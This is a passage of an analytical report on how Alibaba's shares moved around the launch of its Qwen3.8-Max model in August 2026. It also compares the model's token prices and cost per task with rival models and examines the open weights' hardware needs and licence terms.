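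The rise since the end of June looks larger because it starts just after the ADSs' lowest close in a year, US$94.81 on 26 June. It also includes the gain on 3 August, without which the rise was about 27%.

Hong Kong prices show when the gain came. Some of the closes below are worked back from reported percentage changes, so they are approximate.

| Period | Closing price at start and end | Change |
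|---|---|---|
| 8 July | HK$95.8 to HK$107.5 | +HK$11.7 |
| 9 to 16 July | HK$107.5 to HK$116.9 | +HK$9.4 |
| 17 July | HK$116.9 to HK$112.6 | −HK$4.3 |
| 20 July | HK$112.6 to HK$116.8 | +HK$4.2 |
| 21 to 31 July | HK$116.8 to HK$117.0 | +HK$0.2 |
| 3 August | HK$117.0 to HK$125.2 | +HK$8.2 |

More than half of the HK$29.4 rise came before Alibaba released the preview. The gain on 20 July did little more than reverse the loss of 17 July. Qwen3.8-Max can therefore explain less than half of the month's gain, even if it caused all of the gains on 20 July and 3 August.

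### What investors knew by 31 July

On the last trading day of July, Alibaba's shares were within 1% of their close on 16 July, before Kimi K3 came out. The Hang Seng Tech Index was also within 1% of its 16 July close, judging by the figures in *港股强势收高站稳26000点 阿里大模型引爆股价涨超7%* (曾, 2026). Alibaba had therefore lost any gain the preview had given it relative to other technology companies.

Investors may still have valued the preview, since other news was putting downward pressure on the shares. In the week after it came out, President Donald Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese AI models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*. Either step could reduce what Alibaba earns from Qwen abroad.

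Before 3 August, investors already knew the model's size, Alibaba's claim that only Fable 5 was better, and the plan to release the weights. They also knew that Alibaba was aiming the model at programming and office work, where it reported large improvements over Qwen3.7-Max. Anyone who doubted these claims could test the preview. If share prices reflect public information reasonably quickly, repeating these facts on 3 August should have had little effect on Alibaba's shares.

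Investors had not yet seen the final benchmark results, the regular price, the release date for the weights or the office product that Alibaba would offer with the model. They also couldn't tell how many developers would choose it. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the five most-used models in mid-July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, were all Chinese, but none came from Alibaba.

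## The share price rises of 3 August 2026 in Hong Kong and New York

Alibaba's shares rose 7.01% in Hong Kong and 4.13% in New York on Monday 3 August, but ended the day worth almost the same in both markets. The Hong Kong rise was larger mainly because the New York ADSs had already risen on Friday, after Hong Kong closed for the weekend. After adjusting for that and for the wider market, a rise of roughly 3.5% to 5% remains to be explained by the launch and Alibaba's other news.

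### What Alibaba announced

The benchmark results Alibaba published at the launch mainly compared Qwen3.8-Max with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They showed it level with Fable 5 or sometimes ahead, and above Moonshot's Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Biggest AI Model With Performance Rivaling Anthropic* (2026). *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* reported more mixed results, with Qwen3.8-Max beating leading American models on several coding, engineering and multimodal tests but trailing on some tests of general reasoning.

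Alibaba also cited Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth for text and second for vision, according to Sharecast's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful AI model yet* (2026). Some Chinese coverage, including the financial newspaper 中国基金报's report on the day's trading, *阿里巴巴突然大涨* (2026), described the model as second only to the Claude series. Both descriptions could be right if Claude models held the first four places for text, since Alibaba would then be the second-placed developer.

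In an internal test, Qwen3.8-Max spent 16 days building and improving an AI coding tool with little human help. In May, Alibaba had reported a 35-hour run for Qwen3.7-Max. One successful run doesn't show how often such long runs fail, which matters to customers paying by the token.

Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*, was more struck by the speed of development. Alibaba had launched its previous flagship only about two months earlier, while Moonshot took a year to get from Kimi K2 to K3. The drawback for shareholders is that if developers can replace their best models every few months, each model has little time to earn back its cost.

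On the same day, Alibaba opened public testing of QwenWork, a new office agent for companies that runs on the new model. Caixin described it as a combination of three products, and 中国基金报 listed three kinds of agent: one on the user's computer, one in the cloud and one for teams working together. QwenWork matters to Eddie Wu's plan because office agents can bring in both subscriptions and heavy token use. But a public test earns little at first, so any effect on the share price had to come from expected later sales.

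### Trading from Monday morning to the New York close

Alibaba's shares made nearly all of their Hong Kong gain before the lunch break. The table shows how the shares moved in both markets, with each change measured from that market's Friday close.

| Hong Kong time | Point in trading | Alibaba | Wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, Monday | Hong Kong midday break | Nearly +7% | Hang Seng Tech +0.74% |
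| 4 p.m. | Hong Kong close | HK$125.2 (+7.01%) | Hang Seng Tech +0.96% |
| 4:03 p.m. | Early trading before the New York open | +4% | Other Chinese shares mixed |
| 9:30 p.m. | New York open | US$126.61 (+3.6%) | Nasdaq Composite +0.3% |
| 4 a.m., Tuesday | New York close | About US$127.30 (+4.13%) | Nasdaq Composite +2.13% |

The midday figures come from the broker 哈富证券's *港股午评* (2026), and the exact closing gain in Hong Kong comes from 东方财富网's *恒指、恒科飘红，科网股走强，阿里巴巴大涨7%* (2026). RTHK reported the launch at 1:13 p.m., after the shares had made most of their gain. Investors may have been reacting to Alibaba's own announcement, but some of the morning's rise must have had another cause, because the Hong Kong price did not yet reflect Friday's trading in New York.

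The close was Alibaba's highest in nearly two months, according to 曾. Trading across the Hong Kong market was much lighter than the day before, according to *港股收评* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中金在线, and the Hang Seng Tech Index gave up part of an earlier 1.4% gain. Alibaba's rise was therefore not part of a general rush into Hong Kong shares.

ADSs started trading higher in New York as soon as Hong Kong's main session ended. 每日经济新闻's *美股中概股盘前涨跌互现，阿里巴巴涨4%* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business daily, showed Alibaba up 4% while the search company Baidu was up 0.9%, the online retailer JD.com was down 0.5% and the carmaker Li Auto was down 3%. The widely reported 4.5% rise, which would have put the ADSs at about US$127.75, also comes from this early trading, when few shares change hands and prices can shift quickly.

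They opened lower than that. The broker Upstox's *baba share price* page gives US$126.61 as the first price of August, and 3 August was the month's first trading day. This agrees with 第一财经's *美股开盘丨三大指数集体高开 阿里巴巴涨逾3%* (2026), which reported a gain of more than 3% four minutes into the session.

Two reports give slightly different closing gains for Alibaba's ADSs. *8月4日热门中概股多数上涨，阿里巴巴涨4.11%，理想汽车跌3.74%* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 新浪财经 less than 20 minutes after trading ended, gave 4.11%. *美股8月开门红道指新高！* (樊, 2026), published nearly three hours later, gave 4.13%. The difference is only two or three cents per ADS.

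In New York, Alibaba's ADSs rose only about 0.5% from the open to the close, while the Nasdaq Composite rose about 1.8%. American investors accepted the higher price set in Hong Kong but did not push it much further.

### Why the percentages differ

The ADSs closed at US$122.25 on Friday 31 July, up 5.10% for the day, according to *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd (BABA.US)*, a page on Bamboo Works, a site that covers Chinese companies. In Hong Kong, a rise of 7.01% to HK$125.2 implies a Friday close of HK$117.0. Converting the Hong Kong prices into US dollars per ADS, at both ends of the Hong Kong dollar's permitted range, makes all four closes comparable.

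| Close | Local price | US dollars per ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, Friday | HK$117.0 | 119.24 to 120.77 |
| New York, Friday | US$122.25 | 122.25 |
| Hong Kong, Monday | HK$125.2 | 127.59 to 129.24 |
| New York, Monday | About US$127.30 | 127.30 |

Alibaba's ADSs closed in New York on Friday 1.2% to 2.5% above its Hong Kong shares, so the Hong Kong shares would have had to rise by about that much on Monday to match them even if Alibaba had announced nothing. The rise from New York's Friday close to Hong Kong's Monday close was 4.4% to 5.7%, which better measures the response to news over the weekend and on Monday. Combining the two steps gives Hong Kong's 7% rise.

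New York's 4.13% rise needs no such correction because it was measured from a price that already included Friday's gain. By Monday's close, the ADSs were 0.2% to 1.5% below the equivalent Hong Kong price, so American investors valued Alibaba about as highly as Hong Kong investors did. The smaller percentage rise in New York is therefore not a sign that American investors were less impressed by the model.

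Friday's gain may have had more to do with Amazon's results than with Qwen, given the size of the Amazon news. Amazon's shares jumped 15% that day after it reported strong cloud growth, and Alibaba is also a retailer with a large cloud unit. Some investors may also have bought in anticipation of the launch, since Alibaba had promised to release the weights soon. Trading in the ADSs was heavy, at 17 million against a 30-day average of 13 million.

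### How an event study measures the reaction

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share's move came from a particular piece of news. They first measure how the share normally moves with a market index, usually over several months before the event. They then use that relationship to predict the share's return on the day of the news, and treat whatever is left as the abnormal return:

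Abnormal return = share return − α − (β × index return)

Beta (β) measures how much the share usually moves when the index moves. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5% when the index rises 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return on days when the index does not move. It is normally close to zero, but a short measuring period can distort it. According to Upstox, the ADSs lost 23% in June 2026 and gained 27% in July, so an alpha based on June alone could be about −1% a day and one based on July alone about +1%.

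With an alpha of zero and a beta of one, Alibaba's abnormal return in Hong Kong on 3 August was 7.01% − 0.96%, or 6.05%. Google Finance's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd* page lists a beta of 0.79 but doesn't specify the index. The next table shows how much the abnormal return depends on these choices.

| Alibaba's return | Index and its return | Beta | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
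| Hong Kong, +7.01% | Hang Seng Tech, +0.96% | 0.79 | +0.76% | +6.25% |
| Hong Kong, +7.01% | Hang Seng Tech, +0.96% | 1.0 | +0.96% | +6.05% |
| Hong Kong, +7.01% | Hang Seng Tech, +0.96% | 1.5 | +1.44% | +5.57% |
| New York, +4.13% | Nasdaq Golden Dragon China, +0.75% | 1.0 | +0.75% | +3.38% |
| New York, +4.13% | S&P 500, +1.48% | 0.79 | +1.17% | +2.96% |
| New York, +4.13% | Nasdaq Composite, +2.13% | 1.0 | +2.13% | +2.00% |

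Adjusting for beta makes little difference in Hong Kong because the index hardly moved. The choice of index matters more in New York. The Golden Dragon index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in the United States, is probably the best match, because most of the American companies in the other two do not face the same economy or regulators as Alibaba.

Alibaba's own rise also raised the Hong Kong index. If Alibaba made up 8% of the Hang Seng Tech Index, it contributed about 0.56 percentage points of the 0.96% gain, and the other companies rose about 0.4%. Comparing Alibaba with those companies alone would increase its abnormal return to about 6.6%.

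The catch-up with New York is a bigger problem for the Hong Kong estimate. Starting from New York's Friday close and subtracting the full 0.96% rise in the index leaves a gain of 3.4% to 4.8%. The low end is close to the 3.38% found for New York with the Golden Dragon index, so the two estimates are consistent when measured from the same starting point.

The next step in an event study is to compare the abnormal return with the share's typical daily moves. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose or fell by 4% or more on 20 of the 108 trading days from August 2025 to January 2026, which implies a standard deviation of about 3% if daily returns followed a bell curve. The simple Hong Kong estimate of 6.05% is about twice that, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The corrected range of 3.4% to 4.8% is only 1.1 to 1.6 times the standard deviation, which is below the threshold.

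This test is rough. The 3% includes moves in the wider market, so it overstates how much Alibaba's abnormal return normally varies and makes the launch look less unusual than it was. But large jumps in share prices are more common than a bell curve predicts, which makes the launch look more unusual. The rise on 3 August was almost certainly more than a market move, but rises of that corrected size are not rare for Alibaba.

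Event studies are most reliable when they average abnormal returns around many similar events, because the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. With a single launch, the estimate includes the effect of any other news about Alibaba on the same day.

### Chinese AI companies and American technology shares

Shares in other Chinese developers did not clearly rise, although they should have if the launch had mainly persuaded investors that Chinese AI was better than they thought. Nor was there a clear fall in the shares of Alibaba's competitors, which would have been likely if investors had mainly expected Alibaba to take their customers.

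| Company | Business | Market | Change on 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | AI models | Hong Kong | More than +7% |
| Baidu | Search, AI models and cloud | Hong Kong | +3.78% |
| Tencent | Games, social media, AI models and cloud | Hong Kong | +3.20% |
| Z.ai | AI models | Hong Kong | Nearly −5% |
| Kingsoft Cloud | Cloud computing | New York | +6.73% |
| Baidu | Search, AI models and cloud | New York | +1.76% |
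| GDS | Data centres | New York | −0.12% |

The sharpest contrast was between MiniMax and Z.ai, as 每日经济新闻's *香港恒生科技指数收涨0.96% 阿里巴巴涨超7%* (2026) pointed out. MiniMax had news of its own, a new video generator it unveiled on Friday. Z.ai competes more directly with Qwen3.8-Max, since it had the highest-ranked open model in June, and its 5% fall is consistent with investors expecting it to lose customers. But Z.ai's shares had recently moved by 19% and 36% on successive days, so a 5% fall is weak evidence of that.

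The large American technology companies rose strongly. Meta gained 6%, Alphabet and Microsoft almost 5% each, Amazon more than 4.5% and the chip designer Nvidia more than 3%. Amazon's market value passed US$3 trillion for the first time. Apple fell 1.8%, the exception among the largest companies.

樊 linked these gains to the Middle East, so they are weak evidence of how investors saw the Chinese challenge. President Donald Trump had cancelled a planned strike on Iran, which sent American crude oil down 5% and lowered the yield on ten-year US government bonds. Lower oil prices eased worries about inflation and interest rates. Any harm from Qwen3.8-Max to American technology shares was too small to show in such a strong market.

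OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose from a cheap rival, had no listed shares for investors to sell. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic, but these stakes are small next to the three companies' other businesses. All three also rent out computing power, so they can profit from wider use of AI even if customers switch to cheaper models.

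Shares in memory-chip makers fell in Asia. A Hong Kong fund that aims for twice the daily return of the South Korean company SK Hynix lost 16.65%, which implies that SK Hynix itself fell about 8%. The American memory and storage chip makers Micron and SanDisk were down 5% as trading opened in New York, but by the close Micron was up 0.8% and SanDisk more than 6%. The launch was probably not the main cause of the falls, because investors who believed that Alibaba's more efficient model would reduce demand for memory had no obvious reason to change their minds within a few hours.

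Investors reacted very differently to DeepSeek. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17% and lost almost US$600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company, and the Nasdaq Composite fell about 3%. Investors feared that developers would need fewer expensive chips if a Chinese startup could build a leading model cheaply. Kimi K3 revived that fear in July 2026, but by the time Alibaba launched its model, the fear had faded or was at least too weak to stop Nvidia from rising.

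The DeepSeek sell-off also shows how much an event study depends on the choice of date. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, a week before the fall, so a study of the release day alone would have missed one of the largest market reactions to any AI model. A study of the launch day alone could likewise miss a reaction to Qwen3.8-Max, whose preview came out on 19 July and whose weights were due a week after the launch.

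### Other explanations for Alibaba's rise

Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the Swiss private bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Bloomberg that many investors still underestimated Chinese models because of American chip restrictions or general scepticism. Ling said that the gap with the United States was "probably much closer, and narrowing fast", and that Qwen3.8-Max was further proof of this after Kimi K3. Such scepticism could explain why Alibaba's shares rose on a launch that investors had expected. They may have doubted the company's claims in July and believed them more once it published detailed results. This explanation also fits the gains at Baidu and Tencent, but not the fall at Z.ai.

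Another possible cause was unrelated to Qwen. 曾 pointed to media reports that Moonshot had agreed to use a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips belonging to Alibaba. People familiar with the matter said the cluster supplied a considerable part of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models. Moonshot had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because demand for Kimi K3 was so strong, which suggests that it would use all the capacity it could get.

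The Moonshot agreement may have been better evidence about the cloud business than the launch was. Wu had argued in February 2025 that Alibaba could earn money from competitors' models by renting computing power to those competitors, and the agreement was a large example. A customer that already needs the chips is also a more certain source of revenue than a new model with no sales record. Daily share prices cannot separate the effects of the two pieces of news, but minute-by-minute prices might if the Moonshot reports and the launch announcement came out at different times.

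Mainland Chinese investors probably helped as well, buying over HK$11 billion more Hong Kong shares than they sold on 3 August. Morgan Stanley was also recommending adding to Hong Kong holdings in August and September. Both would support the whole market, however, and the Hang Seng Index rose only 0.48%. They cannot explain much of Alibaba's lead over other companies unless mainland buyers concentrated on its shares.

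Analysts at Citi said that because new models appeared so often, businesses were starting to choose the best model and price for each task instead of relying on one supplier. That makes it easier for Alibaba to win customers from American developers, but also to lose them to the next Chinese model.

### Early doubts about the performance claim

Investors pushed up the shares before outsiders had checked Alibaba's results. When the launch made headlines, the company had not published a full table of benchmark scores, a model card (a document describing a model's training, tests and known weaknesses) or a licence, according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap*. Without the full scores, readers could not tell whether Alibaba had emphasised the tests its model did best on. It was also unclear, without a licence, how freely other cloud companies could sell the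 model.

Arena's independent rankings did not fully support Alibaba's claim in July that its model was possibly the most powerful after Fable 5. The model placed fifth for text, behind several Anthropic models, which supports the claim only if all the models ahead of it were versions of Fable 5. The vision ranking was closer to the claim, because only a version of Fable 5 ranked higher. Nikkei Asia's headline on the launch was that the model "falls short of 'second only to Fable 5' claim", according to Byoviral's *Alibaba Releases AI Model With Performance Rivaling Anthropic*, a page that collects news headlines.

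Arena also measures which answers people prefer, not how accurate they are. Voters can judge a short explanation or a picture description fairly easily, but few will check a long piece of code or a legal document before choosing. Alibaba was selling Qwen3.8-Max mainly for that kind of work, so even first place on Arena would have been weak evidence that the model could do it. Artificial Analysis's independent evaluation is dated 5 August, two days after the share price rose.

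### The rise in market value

The HK$8.2 rise per share added roughly US$19 billion to US$21 billion to Alibaba's market value in Hong Kong, depending on the share count used. Google Finance lists the equivalent of 2.49 billion ADSs, while the market value on Bamboo Works' page implies about 2.28 billion. The rise in New York was worth about US$12 billion. Both amounts measure the change in the same company's value, but from different starting points, so adding them would count much of the gain twice.

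The corrected rise of 3.4% to 4.8% was worth about US$10 billion to US$15 billion. Alibaba's shares were trading at 17.7 times its annual profit on 31 July. At that ratio, the gain would be justified if investors expected the day's news to raise annual profit by about US$0.6 billion to US$0.8 billion. Alibaba's whole cloud unit had made an adjusted operating profit of about US$2.1 billion in the year to March 2026, so this was a lot to expect from one model, an office agent still in public testing and a contract with Moonshot.

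## What Qwen3.8-Max cost to use

Alibaba set overseas list prices for Qwen3.8-Max 20% below those of Qwen3.7-Max for both input and output. But the new model used so many more tokens that the average task in Artificial Analysis' tests cost more than twice as much as with Qwen3.7-Max.

### List prices in early August 2026

The first two rows of the table come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens. The last column shows a blended price, calculated with Artificial Analysis' formula.

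| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.00 | 0.25 | 6.00 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | 2.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 | 3.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 | 4.35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | 7.70 |

Moonshot's prices come from its product site, Kimi (2026), and the Claude prices from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card dated 31 August. The GLM-5.2 prices come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI. They match the prices on Z.ai's own *Pricing* page for the previous model, GLM-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the table uses the older prices in *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, because OpenAI did not cut them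 until 21 August. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* confirmed on 30 July that Sol's price was unchanged.

The 20% cut applied to Alibaba's international service, where the company had been charging more than in China. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists both Qwen models at 12 yuan for input and 36 yuan for output in Beijing, so customers in mainland China apparently paid the same as before.

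Some overseas customers had to pay 60% more per token to move to Qwen3.8-Max. QwenCloud, Alibaba's site for developers, had been offering Qwen3.7-Max at half price, $1.25 for input and $3.75 for output. CometAPI's *Qwen 3.8 Max API pricing* noted that this promotion was still running after the new model came out.

### Whether the model cost 40% and 24% as much as its rivals

Some accounts of the launch put Qwen3.8-Max's prices at 40% and 24% of comparable models' prices. These figures match Claude Opus 5 exactly, since $2 is 40% of $5 and $6 is 24% of $25. They match no other competitor in the table. Qwen3.8-Max's prices were 40% and 20% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 67% and 40% of Kimi K3's. Qwen3.8-Max was over a third more expensive than GLM-5.2.

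The comparison may be with Opus 4.8 rather than Opus 5, though, because Anthropic charged the same for both. Opus 4.8 is also closer to Qwen3.8-Max in ability. In the benchmark table that Alibaba's Qwen team published with the weights, Qwen3.8-Max beat Opus 4.8 on six of 12 coding tests and lost on the other six. The table does not include Opus 5.

The percentages are therefore correct for list prices, but the "comparable models" all come from one company and share one price level. The percentages also leave out cached input, for which Qwen3.8-Max cost half as much as either Opus model, so the saving on long agent jobs is smaller than the 24% and 40% figures suggest.

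### Cost per task on the Intelligence Index

Launch reports differed slightly on Artificial Analysis' measurements. The Decoder reported an Intelligence Index score of 56 for Qwen3.8-Max, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported 58. Neither named the version of the index. The lower score probably comes from version 4.1 and the higher from version 4.1.1, which came out the day after Artificial Analysis evaluated the model.

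| Model | Score, probably v4.1 | Cost per task | Score, probably v4.1.1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | $1.14 | 58 | $1.13 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46 | $0.53 | 47 | $0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.86 | 60 | $0.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.57 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 56 | – | 57 | $2.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | – | – | 57 | $0.40 |

All four models with two scores did one to three points better in the second set, so Qwen3.8-Max's rise from 56 to 58 does not mean that it improved.

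Qwen3.8-Max cost 56% as much per task as Opus 4.8, a much smaller saving than the list prices suggest. It cost 36% as much per task as Claude Fable 5, which cost $3.15 per task on version 4.1, even though its token prices were 20% and 12% of Fable 5's.

From the start, Kimi K3 scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max and cost about 25% less per task on both versions, even though Moonshot charged more for every type of token. Muse Spark 1.2 scored one point lower than Qwen3.8-Max at about a third of the cost.

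Qwen3.8-Max cost 115% more per task than Qwen3.7-Max, although its token prices were 20% to 50% lower, depending on the token type. If the mix of token types stayed the same, it must have used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many tokens per task.

Customers got better results for the extra money. On GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, the model's rating rose by 468 points to 1,739. The test uses Elo ratings, where the gap between two models' ratings gives how often each is expected to win. With a 468-point gap, judges should prefer the new model's work to its predecessor's about 94% of the time. Kimi K3 scored lower, at 1,685, so a company buying a model for office work could reasonably choose Qwen3.8-Max even though K3 did better overall.

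On a test of factual knowledge, Qwen3.8-Max answered about 31% of questions correctly, about the same as its predecessor. But on questions it couldn't answer, it guessed 40% of the time, up from 23%. Companies that have to check its answers may therefore spend more on staff time.

### Why a longer job costs so much more

Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, and used 15 times as many input tokens. Input tokens grew faster than steps because the test resends the whole conversation at each step.

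Suppose a job starts with a message of *P* tokens, and each step adds *a* tokens of model output and results from other software. Over *n* steps, the model receives:

Total input = *nP* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Going from 14 steps to 64 multiplies the first part by 4.6 and the second by 22. The formula gives the measured fifteenfold increase when the opening message is about 4.5 times as long as what each step adds.

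The example below therefore uses an opening message of 9,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 more, 500 of them model output. These token counts are invented, but the step counts were measured on GDPval-AA and the prices are list prices. The example assumes the provider caches everything it has already received.

| | Qwen3.7-Max, 14 steps | Qwen3.8-Max, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 308,000 | 4,608,000 |
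| New input | 35,000 tokens, $0.09 | 135,000 tokens, $0.27 |
| Cached input | 273,000 tokens, $0.14 | 4,473,000 tokens, $1.12 |
| Output | 7,000 tokens, $0.05 | 32,000 tokens, $0.19 |
| Total bill | $0.28 | $1.58 |
| Bill without caching | $0.82 | $9.41 |

The job costs almost six times as much on Qwen3.8-Max, even though each token is cheaper. If the model could finish in 14 steps, the job would cost $0.18, about a third less than with Qwen3.7-Max. The cost rose less across the whole index than in this example, partly because the index also includes tests with short questions.

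Cached input accounts for 71% of the $1.58, so its price matters most for this kind of work. If Alibaba had left that price at $0.50, the job would have cost $2.70. Kimi K3 can compete even though its output price is two and a half times as high, because its cached input price is only five cents more. At K3's prices, the job would cost $2.23 if it also took 64 steps, but the same $1.58 if it took 51.

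The bill depends heavily on how well caching works. If the provider failed to reuse a tenth of the cached tokens and charged the full input price for them, the total would rise by half, to $2.36. According to CometAPI, customers can also ask Alibaba to store text they choose for $2.50 per million tokens, and pay $0.17 each time they reuse it. That would reduce the bill to about $1.29.

Alibaba's batch-processing discount is less useful here than caching. It takes 50% off input and output prices for models that support it, but customers cannot combine the two. Halving the $9.41 bill would still leave it three times as high as the cached bill.

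Artificial Analysis' blended price assumes nine input tokens per output token, but real workloads can contain far more input. When the company tested the closed September revision on version 5.0.2 of the index, the model received 14.6 billion input tokens, about 97 for every output token.

Developers can lower the cost by setting the model's reasoning effort to low or medium instead of the default, "xhigh". On Alibaba's own service, they can also switch reasoning off. Less reasoning may make the answers worse, so the setting with the lowest cost per request isn't always the cheapest way to finish a job.

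### The open weights and the hardware they need

Alibaba released the weights on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*. The name gives the model's total and active parameter counts, 2.4 trillion and 95 billion. Each expert layer has 512 experts, and the model sends each token to ten of them, plus one that it always uses.

The downloadable model does less than the one Alibaba sells. It handles only text, so a company that needs the model to read images or video still has to buy access to the hosted version. Users also cannot turn off its reasoning. By default, it handles up to 262,144 tokens at a time, compared with a million on Alibaba's service, though operators can extend this to about a million.

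vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide from the developers of a widely used open-source program for running models, gives the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) required. The weights fill about 4.9 terabytes at full precision. Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes them smaller, at some risk to accuracy.

| Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Nvidia B300 GPUs | Older Nvidia H200 GPUs |
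|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9 TB | 24 | 48 |
| 8 | 2.5 TB | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 1.5 TB | 8 | 16 |

The smallest version fits on a single server with eight B300s. NVIDIA released a 4-bit version, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), on 27 August. Many companies can afford a single server, but they also need enough work to keep it busy.

vLLM's test of the 4-bit model on eight GPUs shows how much this matters. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. With one request at a time, the system processed 108 tokens per second per GPU. With 128 requests at once, it processed 2,170. At Alibaba's prices without caching, that work would bring in about $0.95 per GPU per hour in the first case and $19 in the second.

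A host with steady traffic could therefore charge less than Alibaba and still cover a high hardware cost, while a company with occasional requests would almost certainly save money by paying Alibaba per token. Sharing the GPUs also slows output for each user, from 101 tokens per second to 18 in the test.

The model's design reduces the memory that hosts need for long agent jobs, leaving more for other customers' requests. In most language models, every layer stores information about each earlier token, so memory use grows with the conversation. In 69 of this model's 92 layers, the stored information stays the same size at any conversation length.

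### The licence and who could undercut Alibaba

Alibaba released many earlier Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone sell access to them, but it wrote a new licence for Qwen3.8-Max. Under the new licence, businesses that offer a "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" need a separate agreement if their aggregate revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

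Accounts of the licence differ in ways that could matter to hosts. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* described the second group as coding assistants and appeared to count only revenue from products built on the model. The word "aggregate" suggests a wider measure that could include a company's other sales. On that reading, a large cloud company would need Alibaba's permission before selling any tokens, while a startup could compete without it until it became fairly successful.

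Forkast saw the limit as an attempt to tax or control companies that build competing services on Alibaba's technology. That fits Eddie Wu's plan to earn cloud revenue from free models, because the companies best able to run Qwen3.8-Max cheaply must first negotiate with Alibaba. The rule on work assistants could also protect Alibaba's office agent, QwenWork.

Resellers offered lower prices first, before the weights were available. APIYI's *Qwen3.8-Max Is Live, Listed 17.5％ Below Official* (2026) advertised the model at $1.65 for input and $4.95 for output on launch day. Another reseller, 302.ai, charged $1.80 and $5.30. Alibaba's Beijing prices were about $1.77 and $5.30 at the exchange rate in its June-quarter results, so resellers may have been passing on the lower Chinese price. Alibaba still earns revenue from these sales if resellers buy the tokens from its cloud.

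Independent hosts below the revenue limit could cut prices further. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which has no such limit, and Doubleword's *GLM-5.2* lists the model at $0.93 for input and $3.00 for output, about a third less than Z.ai charges. A similar discount on Qwen3.8-Max would bring its prices to about $1.35 for input and $4 for output.

Large cloud companies have the hardware and customers to offer that kind of discount, but they would probably have to give Alibaba part of their revenue. Open Source For You reported that Alibaba had not settled the percentage. Moonshot asks for up to 30% from companies that earn more than $20 million a year from hosting Kimi K3. If Alibaba asked for 30%, a cloud company that cut the output price by 20%, to $4.80, would keep $3.36 per million tokens.

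Four providers, including Alibaba, were selling access to the open model by the time Artificial Analysis listed it. Some customers may choose a host other than Alibaba for reasons besides price, such as a promise not to keep their data. Vercel, an American company that gives developers access to many models, offers a no-retention option for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

Other developers' models put more immediate pressure on Alibaba's price than other hosts did. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 already cost less per task, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost less than a tenth as much per token. Customers could switch to any of them without waiting for a cheaper host of Qwen3.8-Max.

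## The "death zone" report of 4 August 2026

The day after Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek's V4-Flash had created a "death zone" for models that cost more without being better. According to Artificial Analysis' figures, the zone included American models, DeepSeek's flagship and Alibaba's previous flagship. Qwen3.8-Max was outside it, but Kimi K3 scored higher and cost less.

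### Where the phrase came from

Bloomberg's original headline was "China's AI Blitz Creates 'Death Zone' for Rival US Model Makers", according to a press list from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted the report with "AI advance" in place of "AI Blitz". Other outlets retold it the same day. Sunil (2026) summarised it for the news site American Bazaar in *Chinese AI advances create 'death zone' for US rivals*. The Chinese site 凤凰网 published a version that swapped the axes of the chart behind the phrase "death zone".

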